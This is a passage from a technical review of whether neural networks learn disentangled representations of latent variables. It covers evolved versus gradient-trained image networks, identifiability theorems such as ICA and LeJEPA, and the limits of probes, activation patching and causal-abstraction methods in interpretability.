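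Some networks trained on richer data do develop orderly internal representations. The transformers that predicted five hidden processes at once represented each one separately. *Factorization Regret mediates compositional generalization in latent space* (2026) describes a fully trained recurrent network whose estimates of the hidden variables stayed separate as observations accumulated. On the same problem, a network with only its input and output connections trained became deeply entangled, so training does not always cause the disorder.

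### Breeding, taste and wiring

The two skull networks differ in much more than whether they were trained by gradient descent. The evolved one came from a long line of networks that people selected because they liked the images, and Kumar and colleagues point out that people like symmetry.

The evolved network's history also gives it an advantage in the weight test. Picbreeder made new pictures by randomly changing weights, so a lineage continued only if people found some of its altered copies attractive enough to choose. Over many generations, this should favour networks that change in orderly ways when their weights change, which is what the test measures. The comparison also sets the skull, one of the site's showpieces, against an ordinary training run. However, Kumar and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Huizinga and colleagues, which found well-organised representations to be common among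 Picbreeder's networks.

Kumar and colleagues would not dispute the influence of history, because they think the search process produced the order. But the comparison does not show which part of the process mattered. They cite a 2011 experiment in which Woolley and Stanley used the same evolutionary algorithm to reproduce Picbreeder images as fixed targets, with no people choosing which images to breed. The resulting networks had significantly more units and connections than the originals, which suggests that evolution alone is not enough to produce the order, and that searching without a fixed target helps.

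Earle and colleagues rebuilt the site with AI models choosing the pictures instead of human visitors. The pictures differed clearly from those in the human archive and changed less from one published picture to the next, so who chooses evidently affects which pictures emerge. It is still unknown whether this also affects the order inside the networks, because Earle and colleagues were not trying to reproduce that order.

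The difference in wiring is another possible explanation. The evolved skull network has few connections, while in the layered version every unit in one layer can connect to every unit in the next, so gradient descent had many extra weights to use. Kumar and colleagues tried training the original sparse network from random weights, but all three attempts got stuck before producing a good skull.

Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) had more success in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*. They kept the evolved wiring inside the layered format, randomised the other weights and trained again. With suitable settings, many hidden units became symmetrical, although the network never became as orderly as the original. They also developed a method that prunes a fully connected network by repeatedly removing units that duplicate others in the same layer. The method cut one network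 from 5,477 weights to 343 and left clearer, more symmetrical units.

To measure the effect, they nudged each remaining weight and asked a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, whether the picture still showed the same object. Their method scored above zero on all three images, while three standard pruning methods scored zero at the same network size. The result therefore depended on which connections remained, not only on how many. The score also peaked at a different number of layers for each picture. So gradient descent can find partly organised solutions to these pictures, at least when the architecture rules out most other solutions. This narrows the hypothesis to a claim about gradient descent in networks with many spare connections, which most large networks have.

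### Order along other axes

The activity of a hidden layer is a point in a space with one axis per unit. Other axes are possible, and an orderly representation might look jumbled when viewed along the wrong ones.

No change of axes can make all the trained network's patterns symmetrical. Changing the axes replaces each unit's pattern with a weighted sum of the patterns in its layer, and a weighted sum of symmetrical patterns is symmetrical. If some set of axes had only symmetrical patterns, every unit would be symmetrical too, but some of the network's units are lopsided. There could still be axes that divide the activity into a symmetrical part, which draws the skull, and a remainder that cancels out before the output.

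Kumar and colleagues offer three pieces of evidence that the disorder is not an artefact of the units:

1. They redrew the trained network's activity along its principal components, the perpendicular directions in which the activity varies most. The patterns looked slightly more organised, but nowhere near as organised as the evolved network's.
2. They changed groups of weights along random directions instead of one weight at a time. The evolved network still produced orderly variations, and the trained one produced meaningless distortions.
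3. They trained ordinary networks in which every hidden unit simply replaces negative values with zero, in case the evolved network's unusual mix of functions was to blame. These networks were disordered too.

The results along random directions are good evidence that the two networks differ, since the contrast does not depend on any particular axes. They are weaker evidence that the trained network has no orderly axes. If it had a few, almost every random direction would mix them together, so finding them would take a deliberate search.

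### Modules that single units do not reveal

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, searched other networks in this way. They call a network modular with respect to two functions if removing one part of its activity damages only the first function, and removing another part damages only the second. They looked for these parts in three ways. The strictest assigns whole units to each function. The next allows rotating the axes, and the loosest allows any invertible linear map, so the new axes need not be perpendicular. Activity that belongs to neither function goes into a remainder.

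One test used recurrent networks that received noisy evidence about motion and colour, and a signal for which one to report. The intact networks answered correctly about 87 per cent of the time on both, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Removing the motion part found by the linear map reduced accuracy on motion to 51 per cent, but on colour only to 84. Removing the colour part reduced accuracy on colour to 56 per cent, but on motion only to 85.

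Saha and colleagues summarise such results in an index equal to the smaller of the two intended drops minus the larger of the two unintended ones, or zero if the difference is negative. Here those drops are 0.31 and 0.04, and the index is about 0.28 when calculated from the unrounded figures.

They also trained networks on 11 tasks at once and tried to separate two unrelated tasks: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and judging which of two stimuli is stronger. Some networks used softplus units, whose activity can grow without limit, and others used tanh units, whose activity levels off at both ends. Both kinds of network exceeded 95 per cent accuracy on every task.

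| How the search divides the activity | Motion and colour | Two of 11 tasks, softplus | Two of 11 tasks, tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| By whole units | about 0 | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| After a rotation | about 0 | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| After any invertible linear map | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The tanh networks appear to have no modules when judged by their units alone. Changing the axes reveals modules, but a rotation is not enough to reveal them in the motion and colour networks.

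A flexible enough map might create a division itself, so Saha and colleagues ran several controls. For each motion and colour network, they tried 100 random maps that stretched the activity by the same amounts as the learned map. The random maps had an average index of 0.0009, compared with 0.26 for the learned maps in the same comparison. Maps learned from shuffled answers averaged 0.01. The method also failed, as it should, to separate tasks that share most of their computation. For example, the best index was 0.05 when the two tasks were judging two stimuli shown together and judging the same stimuli with a delay between them.

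The evidence from larger networks is less direct. Saha and colleagues applied the method to image networks, separating a picture's content from its artistic style, and to language models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, separating grammar from meaning. They checked whether an input's nearest neighbours in each part shared the property that part was meant to capture, but did not remove anything from the networks. In one image transformer, neighbours in the style part were 16 times as likely to share an image's style as neighbours in the content part. With shuffled labels, the ratio fell to about 1, the level expected by chance. The separation was weak in the ResNet family of image networks, which was the main exception.

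The random maps missed a division that a learned map found easily. This is the most relevant result for the skull, because the random directions that Kumar and colleagues tried could have missed a division too. Principal components may not help either, because they are always perpendicular and the motion and colour parts were not. A learned search on the trained skull network would be a fairer test.

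Even if such a search succeeded, it would mainly address the claim that the network is entangled. Saha and colleagues test whether a network separates two functions, while fracture means it handles one function in two unrelated ways. If an image network had separate machinery for the left and right halves of a face, both would belong to the content part, and the network would still count as modular. Detecting fracture would require dividing a single function, for instance by removing whatever draws the skull's left eye and checking whether the network still draws the right one.

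## The view that it depends on the data, the network and the objective

Some trained networks represent the hidden parts of a system separately, while others, such as the one trained to draw a skull, reach a low loss with disorderly internal representations. A third view is that the outcome depends on how the latent variables behave, what the loss rewards and which solutions the network tends towards. The theorems behind this view concern identifiability, which is whether the data and the training objective together determine the latent variables.

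### Different causes, same data

In statistics, a model is a family of probability distributions, one for each setting of its parameters. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) defines a model as identifiable if no two settings give the same distribution. In symbols, if P(x; θ₁) = P(x; θ₂) for every possible observation x, then θ₁ = θ₂.

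They illustrate this with a coin. If the only parameter is the chance of heads, enough tosses will reveal it, so the model is identifiable. Now suppose a computer simulates each toss by drawing a hidden number from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and outputs heads if the number is zero or more. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 gives heads 69 per cent of the time, and so does a mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 4. No number of tosses can distinguish these two settings. A better learning method would not help, because identifiability is a property of the model, not of the method used to fit it.

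Some ambiguities do little harm. It rarely matters whether a representation gives a position in metres or centimetres, so theorems usually guarantee recovery of the latent variables only up to certain symmetries, such as a change of scale. Other ambiguities are more harmful because they mix the variables together.

### Rotating two Gaussian variables

Suppose a camera photographs a lamp, and the photographs differ only in the lamp's horizontal position, z₁, and its brightness, z₂. The two are independent, and each has a standard Gaussian distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. Their joint probability density is

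p(z₁, z₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2).

The density depends only on z₁² + z₂², the squared distance from the origin. A rotation by an angle θ gives two new variables,

u₁ = z₁ cos θ + z₂ sin θ and u₂ = −z₁ sin θ + z₂ cos θ.

Rotation does not change distances from the origin, so u₁ and u₂ have the same density as z₁ and z₂ and are also independent standard Gaussian variables. With θ = 45°, u₁ is an equal blend of position and brightness. A lamp at (1, 1) has the new values (1.41, 0), and a lamp at (1, −1) has (0, −1.41).

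No one can tell from the photographs which pair of variables is the right one. If one process turns z₁ and z₂ into photographs, another could start from u₁ and u₂, rotate them back to z₁ and z₂, and then do the same. Both would produce the same photographs with the same probabilities, whatever the angle of rotation.

Other distributions are less symmetrical. If position and brightness were spread evenly over a fixed range, their values would fill a square. Rotating the square by 45° gives a diamond, in which u₂ must be zero whenever u₁ is at its maximum, so the new variables are not independent. When the data are weighted sums of the latent variables, requiring independence can therefore identify the correct angle. Independent component analysis uses this principle to separate mixed signals. It recovers non-Gaussian latent variables up to order, sign and scale, a result that Hyvärinen and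 colleagues trace to proofs by Darmois and Skitovich in the 1950s.

### When the data are not weighted sums

A photograph is a nonlinear function of a lamp's position and brightness. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999) showed in *Nonlinear independent component analysis* that if the process that produces the data can be any smooth, invertible function, infinitely many sets of independent variables always fit the data.

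A construction that Darmois published in 1952 shows that different pairs of independent latent variables can account for the same data. People's heights and weights, for example, are related. Replacing each person's weight with its percentile among people of the same height gives a variable that is independent of height, because the percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100 at every height. No information is lost, since a height and a percentile together determine a weight. Height and this percentile could therefore be the independent latent variables, but so could weight and the percentile of a person's height among people of the same weight. The construction can also start from a mixture of height and weight.

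Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a related result for learners that receive only individual observations, without labels. If two or more independent latent variables have a probability density, they can be recoded in infinitely many ways that keep their distribution the same but make every new variable depend on every old one.

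The result also holds for distributions that a simple rotation would change. One can convert each variable to a Gaussian by matching percentiles, rotate, and convert back. Suppose two latent variables are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and have the values 0.9 and 0.5. With a 45° rotation, this procedure gives new values of 0.82 and 0.18. If only the second latent variable rises, to 0.6, both new values change, to 0.86 and 0.23.

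These results leave open whether a learner's inductive bias might still select the true latent variables. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training more than 12,000 models on seven sets of images with known latent variables. They used six methods meant to separate the variables, each at six strengths, with 50 random starts at each strength. The random start and the strength seemed to matter more than the method. The researchers found no reliable way to identify well-separated models without knowing the true variables. They conclude that success requires assumptions about both the learner and the data. The learner must favour one solution, and that solution must be the true one for the data.

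Many data sets also contain information about each observation, such as its time or source. In a film of the lamp, for example, the lamp's position at any moment is independent of its brightness at every moment. A false pair of variables would have to satisfy all these constraints at once. Hyvärinen and colleagues review proofs that, under further conditions, such constraints determine each latent variable up to a stretching of its scale. Changes in the variables' distribution can provide similar constraints, for instance when it differs between countries and each observation is labelled with its country. Some training objectives use these constraints to recover individual latent variables.

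### Two views of one scene

Klindt and colleagues' theorem also relies on relations between observations. It concerns LeJEPA, a method that Balestriero and LeCun proposed in 2025 for training networks without labels. (JEPA stands for joint-embedding predictive architecture.) The network receives two related views of a scene, such as two frames of a video, and produces a representation of each. The loss has two parts:

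- **Alignment** is the average squared distance between the two representations. A network could reduce this to zero by giving every image the same representation.
- **Gaussianity** prevents that by penalising the network if its representations, taken over many images, do not follow a standard Gaussian distribution with independent components.

The theorem assumes N independent latent variables, each with a standard Gaussian distribution. Between the two views, each one changes according to

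z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η,

where η is new standard Gaussian noise and ρ, a number between 0 and 1, is the correlation between the views. An unknown process turns the latent variables into images. It can be highly non-linear, but the network must be flexible enough to undo it. The network has exactly N outputs.

Let h(z) be the network's representation when the latent variables are z. Klindt and colleagues prove that if h(z) has exactly the required Gaussian distribution, the alignment loss is at least 2(1 − ρ)N, and it reaches this minimum only if h(z) = Qz, where Q is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. At the minimum, the network has therefore undone the unknown process that acted on the latent variables, apart from the transformation Q.

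### Why curved features lose

The proof compares how much different features change between the two views. Each output has a variance of 1, so the average squared difference between its values in the two views is 2 − 2c, where c is their correlation. Reducing the alignment loss therefore means increasing the correlation.

Suppose the views correlate at ρ = 0.9. An output equal to z then has a correlation of 0.9 between the views, but an output based on z² has a correlation of only ρ², or 0.81. This is because the average of z′² over the noise, for a given z, is ρ²z² + (1 − ρ²), so the amount by which z² differs from its mean of 1 shrinks by a factor of ρ². The product of two different latent variables also has a correlation of 0.81, because each factor contributes 0.9. A purely cubic feature has a correlation of 0.9³, or about 0.73.

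Any output can be split into linear, quadratic, cubic and higher-degree parts using the Hermite polynomials, which begin z, z² − 1 and z³ − 3z. For Gaussian variables, parts of different degree are uncorrelated, even between the two views. The correlation of the whole output is therefore the average of the parts' correlations (0.9, 0.81, 0.73 and so on), weighted by each part's share of the variance. An output that is 80 per cent linear and 20 per cent quadratic has a correlation of 0.882, which raises its alignment loss from 0.2 to 0.236. Only a purely linear output reaches 0.9. If all N outputs are linear, uncorrelated and of equal variance, they form a rotation or reflection of the latent variables.

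An experiment by Klindt and colleagues shows why Gaussianity is not enough. They took two latent variables and rotated each point by an angle that grew with its distance from the origin, which twists the plane into a spiral. The twisted data are still exactly Gaussian, so a network that copied them would satisfy the Gaussianity part of the loss. Alignment rules out the copy because the copy is a curved function of the latent variables, and the trained network did undo the spiral.

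The guarantee also weakens gradually. If ρ is 0.9, the outputs are uncorrelated with variance 1, and the alignment loss is 0.018 above its minimum, then the average squared distance between the representation and some rotation or reflection of the latent variables is at most 0.11. Next-move prediction has no such guarantee in the tall version of Connect-4, where a model that ignored the board was almost always right.

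### Why the latent variables must be Gaussian

Klindt and colleagues also prove a converse. They consider worlds in which the latent variables are independent, keep the same distribution from view to view, and change partly through added noise that does not depend on their values. Within this class, only Gaussian latent variables guarantee linear recovery.

Suppose random jolts of constant strength push a latent variable about. For its distribution to stay the same, something must keep pulling the variable back. A linear feature decays at a steady rate only if this pull is proportional to the distance from the centre, as with a spring. Constant jolts and a spring-like pull produce a Gaussian distribution. If the variable instead wanders freely between two walls, nothing pushes it back until it hits one. The feature that is best preserved from one view to the next is then half a cosine wave,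 which flattens near the walls. A representation based on this feature would keep the values in the right order but compress the range near its ends.

Independent component analysis fails only when the variables are Gaussian. The two results are compatible because independent component analysis tries to recover the individual variables, whereas the LeJEPA theorem does not determine the rotation. *SplitJEPA* (Hua, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that this rotation can still mix factors that ought to be separate. For the lamp, every output might respond to both position and brightness, although a linear probe could still recover both. The paper's method reduces the mixing by using extra pairs of views in which certain factors stay the same.

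### Experiments that break the assumptions

When the assumptions held, Klindt and colleagues recovered as many as 2,048 latent variables almost perfectly (R² above 0.999). With 4,096 variables, R² fell to 0.66 when each training step used 256 examples but returned to 0.999 with 1,024 examples, so the failure came from too little data per step. Of the latent distributions they tested, the Gaussian gave the best recovery, as the theorem predicts.

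Their most realistic test used images of a simulated robot arm whose two joint angles were the latent variables. In one condition, they drew pairs of arm positions from the Gaussian process that the theorem assumes. In the other, they took the pairs from recordings of a trained controller moving the arm towards targets. Both conditions used the same arm, camera and loss.

With Gaussian pairs at a correlation of 0.99, a weighted sum of the joint angles explained 95 per cent of the variation in the representation, but with the controller's movements it never explained more than 50 per cent. A linear probe still did fairly well in the best of these runs, with an R² of 0.80 for the shoulder and 0.78 for the wrist, so a probe could succeed even when the representation as a whole was not linear.

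The controller's movements violated several assumptions. The angles were not Gaussian, the wrist changed faster than the shoulder, and the shoulder sometimes turned past the point where its angle wraps round. Klindt and colleagues also tested every network on Gaussian arm positions, which were less like the training data for the networks trained on the controller's movements. The experiment shows that the choice of data can matter a lot, but not how much each of these differences contributed.

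They examined differences in speed separately. If a slow latent variable has a correlation of 0.99 between views and a fast one has 0.9, the square of the slow variable has a correlation of 0.98, which is still higher than the fast variable's. A network with two outputs can therefore reduce alignment loss by representing the slow variable twice, directly and through its square, and omitting the fast one. Their networks did this. In a video where the light changes slowly and a ball moves quickly, the network might omit the ball.

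The number of outputs matters too. When the data had eight latent variables and the network had fewer than eight outputs, the network preserved as many dimensions of the latent space as it had outputs and lost the rest. With more than eight outputs, recovery stayed high in most runs, though networks with many more than eight sometimes lost a variable.

Most ordinary training does not meet the theorem's conditions, because the usual losses for classifying images or predicting the next token have no alignment or Gaussianity term. LeJEPA has both terms, but in natural images the latent variables may depend on each other and change at different speeds. Klindt and colleagues accept that observations alone cannot show whether the latent variables are Gaussian. They argue that the variables that matter for a task are often sums of many small influences, and that such sums tend towards a Gaussian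 distribution. This argument is less plausible for a variable like the counter, which has only five positions and a wall at each end.

### Many tasks and a preference for simple functions

Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025), in *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, assume that the network prefers simple functions, and do not require a special loss. They ask when recovering the latent variables first is the simplest way to perform many tasks.

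The latent variables are treated as d bits, each equal to −1 or 1, since computers store all numbers as bits. Any function of such bits can be written as a weighted sum of products of the bits, and its *degree* is the number of bits in the longest product. Reporting z₁ has degree 1, while reporting whether z₁ and z₂ match has degree 2 because it requires the product z₁z₂. If a network works in stages, its total complexity is the sum of the stages' degrees.

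For a single task, a direct solution is never more complex than one that first computes a general representation, since the representation may include information that the task does not need. With many tasks, the network needs to compute the representation only once. Zhang and colleagues prove that sharing it gives a less complex solution overall if the reductions in complexity on all the tasks add up to more than d², where d is the number of latent variables. With ten latent variables and a reduction of two degrees per task, this takes more than 50 tasks. The network that Kumar and colleagues trained to draw one skull was close to the single-task case, so this theory gives no reason to expect it to learn a general representation of skulls.

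The theory must also explain why the shared representation would consist of the true latent variables. With two bits, a network could represent z₁ and z₁z₂ instead of z₁ and z₂. It would lose no information, because multiplying z₁ by z₁z₂ gives z₂. Reporting z₂ would then have degree 2 instead of 1, but reporting whether the bits match would have degree 1 instead of 2. If the tasks are drawn evenly from all possible functions of the latent variables, these changes cancel out, and the average degree is the same for every representation that preserves all the information.

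The balance changes if simple tasks are more common. In the main theorem, each task is drawn in two steps. The first picks a maximum degree between 1 and d, each with nonzero probability, and the second picks a random function of the latent variables within that limit. As the number of tasks grows without bound, the simplest representation is the true latent variables, up to order and sign. This fills a gap in the earlier argument that many tasks leave few solutions, because the preference for low degree affects how a network encodes the cases it must distinguish.

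However, the result depends heavily on its assumption about tasks. A task counts as "simple" if it is simple in terms of the true latent variables, and the theorem requires some tasks of degree 1, whose answers can be the latent variables themselves. A network trained on such answers is partly learning the latent variables from labels. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and conjecture that these tasks are unnecessary in many settings.

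Ordinary training fits the assumptions of this theorem better than those of the LeJEPA theorem. Zhang and colleagues suggest that next-token prediction amounts to many tasks, and they cite evidence that many kinds of network favour low-degree functions of bits. But the theorem assumes that the network finds the lowest-degree solution and performs every task perfectly, whereas gradient descent only reduces the loss and may favour low degree only loosely. Nobody has a list of the latent variables behind a body of text, so it is also hard to check whether the tasks implicit in the text are simple in terms of those variables.

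### What counts as simple depends on the network

A function that is simple for one kind of network may be complex for another. Zhang and colleagues prove that their result still holds if the network's building blocks preserve the degree of every product of bits. They also prove that some sets of building blocks do not preserve it, and that the simplest representation can then be a scrambled version of the latent variables.

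Zhang and colleagues trained networks to fit quadratic and cubic curves over a limited range. The standard networks used ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, so they built curves out of straight pieces. Such a network can fit a curve closely within the training range, but its prediction continues in a straight line outside it. Zhang and colleagues then replaced half of the ReLU units in each layer with units that either squared their input or passed it on unchanged. The new networks predicted the curves much better outside the training range.

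A similar change helped transformers predict the path of a single object following a parabola and the paths of two colliding objects. Both the standard and modified transformers had almost no training error, but the modified one made smaller errors on speeds and sizes absent from the training data. The architecture thus affected which of several low-loss solutions the network reached. However, the experiments tested only the transformers' predictions, not whether their hidden activity contained the latent variables.

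Zhang and colleagues also prove that recovering the latent variables can greatly reduce error in testing. Suppose each training example has at most a certain number of latent bits equal to −1, while in testing all combinations are equally likely. For some tasks that the latent variables make much simpler, every lowest-degree direct solution then has a mean-squared error above 1 in testing, which is worse than always answering 0, since the correct answers are −1 and 1. A solution that uses the true latent variables can have zero error.

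### Variables without their rules

A mechanism also includes the rules that link its variables, and these theorems establish much less about rules. At the optimum, the LeJEPA representation changes between views with the same probabilities as the latent variables, up to the rotation. But most of this rule is already assumed in the theorem, since every variable must drift towards its mean at the same rate and none may affect any other. The theorem does not cover a world in which one ball knocks another off course, because the balls' movements are not independent.

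Klindt and colleagues also say that their theorems do not prove a network will learn the effects of actions, such as how a robot's push on an object changes the latent variables. The paper does show that a rotated representation would not make such rules harder to learn. A linear rule, for example, stays linear. The theorem by Zhang and colleagues assumes no particular relations between the latent variables and does not describe how they change over time, so a network would learn such rules only if its tasks required them.

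Even perfect knowledge of the variables may not be enough to tell which one affects the other. Hyvärinen and colleagues give the example of two observed variables, x₁ and x₂. In one mechanism, x₁ influences x₂ through x₂ = bx₁ + e₂, where e₂ is independent noise. In the other, x₂ influences x₁ through x₁ = bx₂ + e₁. If the variables are Gaussian with variance 1 and b is 0.6, both mechanisms give a correlation of 0.6 and the same distribution. A network that fitted this distribution perfectly would have no basis for predicting what happens if someone changes x₁ directly. If the noise is not Gaussian, the direction can be identified from the distribution, provided that the effects are linear, the noise terms are independent and there are no feedback loops.

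## What probes, interventions and new tasks can show

The three views differ on whether networks use the variables that a probe can read from them, what small networks learn, what networks learn from physical data, and whether larger models come closer to representing the mechanism. The evidence on all four questions comes mainly from probes, interventions and tests on new tasks. Each of these methods can give misleading results, so the answers depend partly on how the methods work.

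### What a probe does by itself

Between about 2016 and 2019, many researchers used probes to look for properties such as word class and sentence length in the activity of language networks. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) credit this work with producing a rich catalogue of the information present in networks, but warn that deciding what its presence proves takes care.

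A powerful probe could work out the counter's position from the raw moves by itself. It would do at least as well on the moves as on any hidden layer, because no layer can hold more information about the position than the moves do.

Researchers have several ways to estimate how much of a score comes from the probe itself. In a control task, which Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019, researchers give each word an arbitrary label and train the same kind of probe to predict it. The network cannot have learned these labels, so a high score shows that the probe can memorise them. Researchers can also train the probe on an untrained network with random weights. Such a network scrambles its input but may preserve most of the information in it, and Garg notes in *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) that probes can reach high accuracy on random networks.

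Garg proposes reading every score against two reference points. The *floor* is the best score that some simpler part of the input allows, and the *ceiling* is the best score that the whole input allows. The gap between them is the headroom, and the probe's share of it is

(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Garg's main example uses transformers trained to combine the results of several studies. The input gives each study's estimated effect and its sampling variance, which measures the estimate's uncertainty. The true effects also vary between studies by an amount the input does not give. The ideal weight for a study is 1 divided by the sum of its sampling variance and this hidden variance, so a network has to infer the hidden variance from how widely the estimates scatter. The probe's target was the logarithm of the total weight.

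The probe scored 0.64 (R²). The best possible score was 0.01 using the sampling variances alone and 0.82 using the whole input, so the probe covered (0.64 − 0.01) / (0.82 − 0.01), or 78 per cent, of the gap between them. On data with relatively larger sampling variances, the network's prediction error rose at least twelvefold and the probe's score fell to 0.40. The score fell because the new data contained less information about the target. The best possible scores were now 0.09 and 0.47, and the probe still covered 82 per cent of the gap, so its lower score is not evidence that the representation had broken down.

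For the counter, the floor depends on which part of the input is treated as the simpler part. If that part is the number of moves in each direction, the floor and the ceiling are both 1, because those numbers determine the position. No probe score could then show that the network had calculated anything.

Real data can also have a high floor. Li and colleagues point out that simple counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough linear model of many facts, including some about geography. Garg re-examined four influential studies of language models, on geography, Othello, truth and user demographics, and tested their claims against a floor computed from the text alone. Some claims held up, but the text largely explained others.

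If a probe beats a suitable baseline, the network has made information easier to read than it was in the simpler input, but this does not show that later layers use the information. Vafa and colleagues add that a probe may be able to read several descriptions of the world from the same activity, so probing cannot establish which one the network uses.

### Swapping activity between inputs

Activation patching tests more directly whether a network uses the information it encodes. It takes activity from a run on one input, the source, and inserts it into a run on another, the base. The inserted values come from a real input, so the network can produce each of them.

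In a test of *causal abstraction*, researchers make corresponding swaps in the network and in an algorithm that the network might implement, then check whether the outputs match. The proportion of swaps for which they match is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does. One algorithm checks each pair separately and then compares the results. Suppose the base is two circles followed by a star and a moon. The answer is no, because only the first pair matches. If the first pair in the source does not match, copying that result into the base changes the algorithm's answer to yes, because both results are now "no match". A network that follows the algorithm should also change its answer when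 researchers copy the corresponding activity from the source.

Researchers first have to find that activity. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) defines an alignment as an assignment of each variable in the algorithm to a set of variables in the network, with a rule for translating their values. According to *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026), this is needed because agreement under interventions does not by itself show where the network represents each variable.

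In a network trained on the matching task, no assignment of whole units fitted the algorithm, but researchers found a fit after rotating the axes of a hidden layer. They chose the rotation with distributed alignment search, which keeps the network's weights fixed and uses gradient descent to find a rotation that makes the swaps produce the algorithm's answers.

### When the map does the work

Because researchers train the map from activity to variables, it can have the same problem as a powerful probe. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit that checks the first pair and also calculates the final answer directly from all four objects. It never checks the second pair separately, but the first pair's result and the final answer together determine the second pair's result. A flexible enough map can therefore translate this circuit into the algorithm that checks both pairs, but a linear map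 cannot. So whether the circuit implements the algorithm depends on which maps are allowed.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves much more generally that, with no limit on the map, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves the task. The proof assumes that the possible inputs are countable, as texts are, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order. It also assumes that every layer gives different inputs different activity and that, for every possible output, each layer has some activity that produces it.

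The result depends mainly on the last two assumptions. Because each input produces distinct activity in the network, the map can in effect identify the input and calculate the algorithm's variables from it. After a swap, the map can supply activity that makes the network give the answer the algorithm requires. The network therefore only has to preserve its input and be able to produce every answer.

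Sutter and colleagues got similar results even when the network could not do the task. On the task with two pairs of objects, a non-linear map reached more than 80 per cent accuracy with an untrained network. They also tested language models from the Pythia family on sentences in which one person gives something to another and the model has to name the recipient. With a non-linear map, untrained models of every size matched an algorithm for this task perfectly.

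Some matches can still be informative, and testing maps on new kinds of input and on untrained networks can expose many of the false ones. In the largest model, with 410 million parameters, the non-linear map matched the algorithm almost perfectly throughout the model's training, even before the model began to learn the task at around step 3,000. But the map failed when the test sentences contained names that were absent from its own training data. A linear map came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and its accuracy roughly followed the model's.

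Allowing only linear maps is another remedy, but it may rule out real representations. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that use a nonlinear code, in which the direction of the activity vector encodes a symbol's identity and the vector's magnitude encodes the symbol's position in a sequence. They argue that the choice of maps should depend on the purpose of the explanation. Sutter and colleagues (2025) would choose the maps case by case, but acknowledge that they have no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity.

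### False matches with linear maps

Linear maps also have problems. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model with one extra unit that records whether a sentence's subject is a man or a woman. The unit has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect the output. A separate direction in the model's activity controls whether the next verb is singular or plural.

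Suppose the first coordinate of the activity is the extra unit, with −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, and the second controls the verb, which becomes plural above 0.5. Two sentences with singular subjects, one about a man and one about a woman, might then have the activities (−1, 0) and (1, 0). The variable found by a linear map can be the diagonal between these two axes. Copying the woman's value on the diagonal into the man's sentence adds (1, 1) to its activity, which moves it from (−1, 0) to (0, 1) and makes the verb plural. The swap makes it look as if female subjects cause plural verbs, although the model has no such rule.

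Sutter and colleagues found maps like this in a real language model, Pythia-1b. They also tested a more plausible variable, the carried 1 in two-digit addition, in Llama 3.1 8B. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 has a carry, and 18 + 11 = 29 doesn't. If the model uses the carry, copying its value from the second sum into the first should change the first answer from 91 to 81.

The researchers could not find such a variable with a rotation, but they could with a slightly more flexible map that also stretched and skewed two of the rotated dimensions. Removing those two dimensions lowered the model's accuracy on addition only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while removing two random dimensions left it at 99.1. The two dimensions were therefore enough to control the answer but hardly necessary for addition. Networks can sometimes compensate for missing parts, so this is strong evidence, but not proof, that the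 model does not use these dimensions to add.

Researchers disagree somewhat about when such a match is false. Makelov and colleagues (2024) described a related illusion, in which the map relies on activity that later layers ignore. Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine representation may also lie partly in directions that later layers ignore. Sutter and colleagues (2026) think a match is false if it joins two directions that are causally unrelated in the model, though they admit that "causally unrelated" is hard to define for a deep network. In their example of a real grammatical rule, which links singular subjects to singular verbs, the direction that separated the inputs also steered the output, whereas for the carry the two directions were perpendicular.

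A successful swap shows that researchers can control the output through the chosen activity. To show that the network itself uses the variable, they also need evidence that removing it worsens the network's performance.

### Several explanations of one network

A network may also have more than one explanation that passes the usual tests. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) describes a network with two hidden layers of three units, trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The researchers chose a small network so they could test every possible *circuit*, a subset of units and connections that carries out the task.

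One study found 85 circuits in a network that each computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. On average, each circuit's units could be interpreted as logic gates in about 536 different ways, all consistent with their activity. The researchers also used interventions to test whether the network matched two algorithms for XOR. Both matched perfectly, with a total of 159 perfect mappings between the algorithms and the network.

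As the hidden layers widened from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. The number fell with training on more logic gates at once, up to four gates, which supports the argument that training on many tasks leaves fewer solutions. In a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, one part had 3,209 valid circuits.

Méloux and colleagues point out that several explanations of a network may work equally well if the purpose is to predict or control it. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, for example, describe the world differently but make identical predictions. For anyone who wants a single explanation, they suggest stricter tests, such as requiring the explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out. Choosing the circuit with the fewest parts did not single out one explanation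 in their experiments. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) instead tests whether two networks share an interpretation without first interpreting either.

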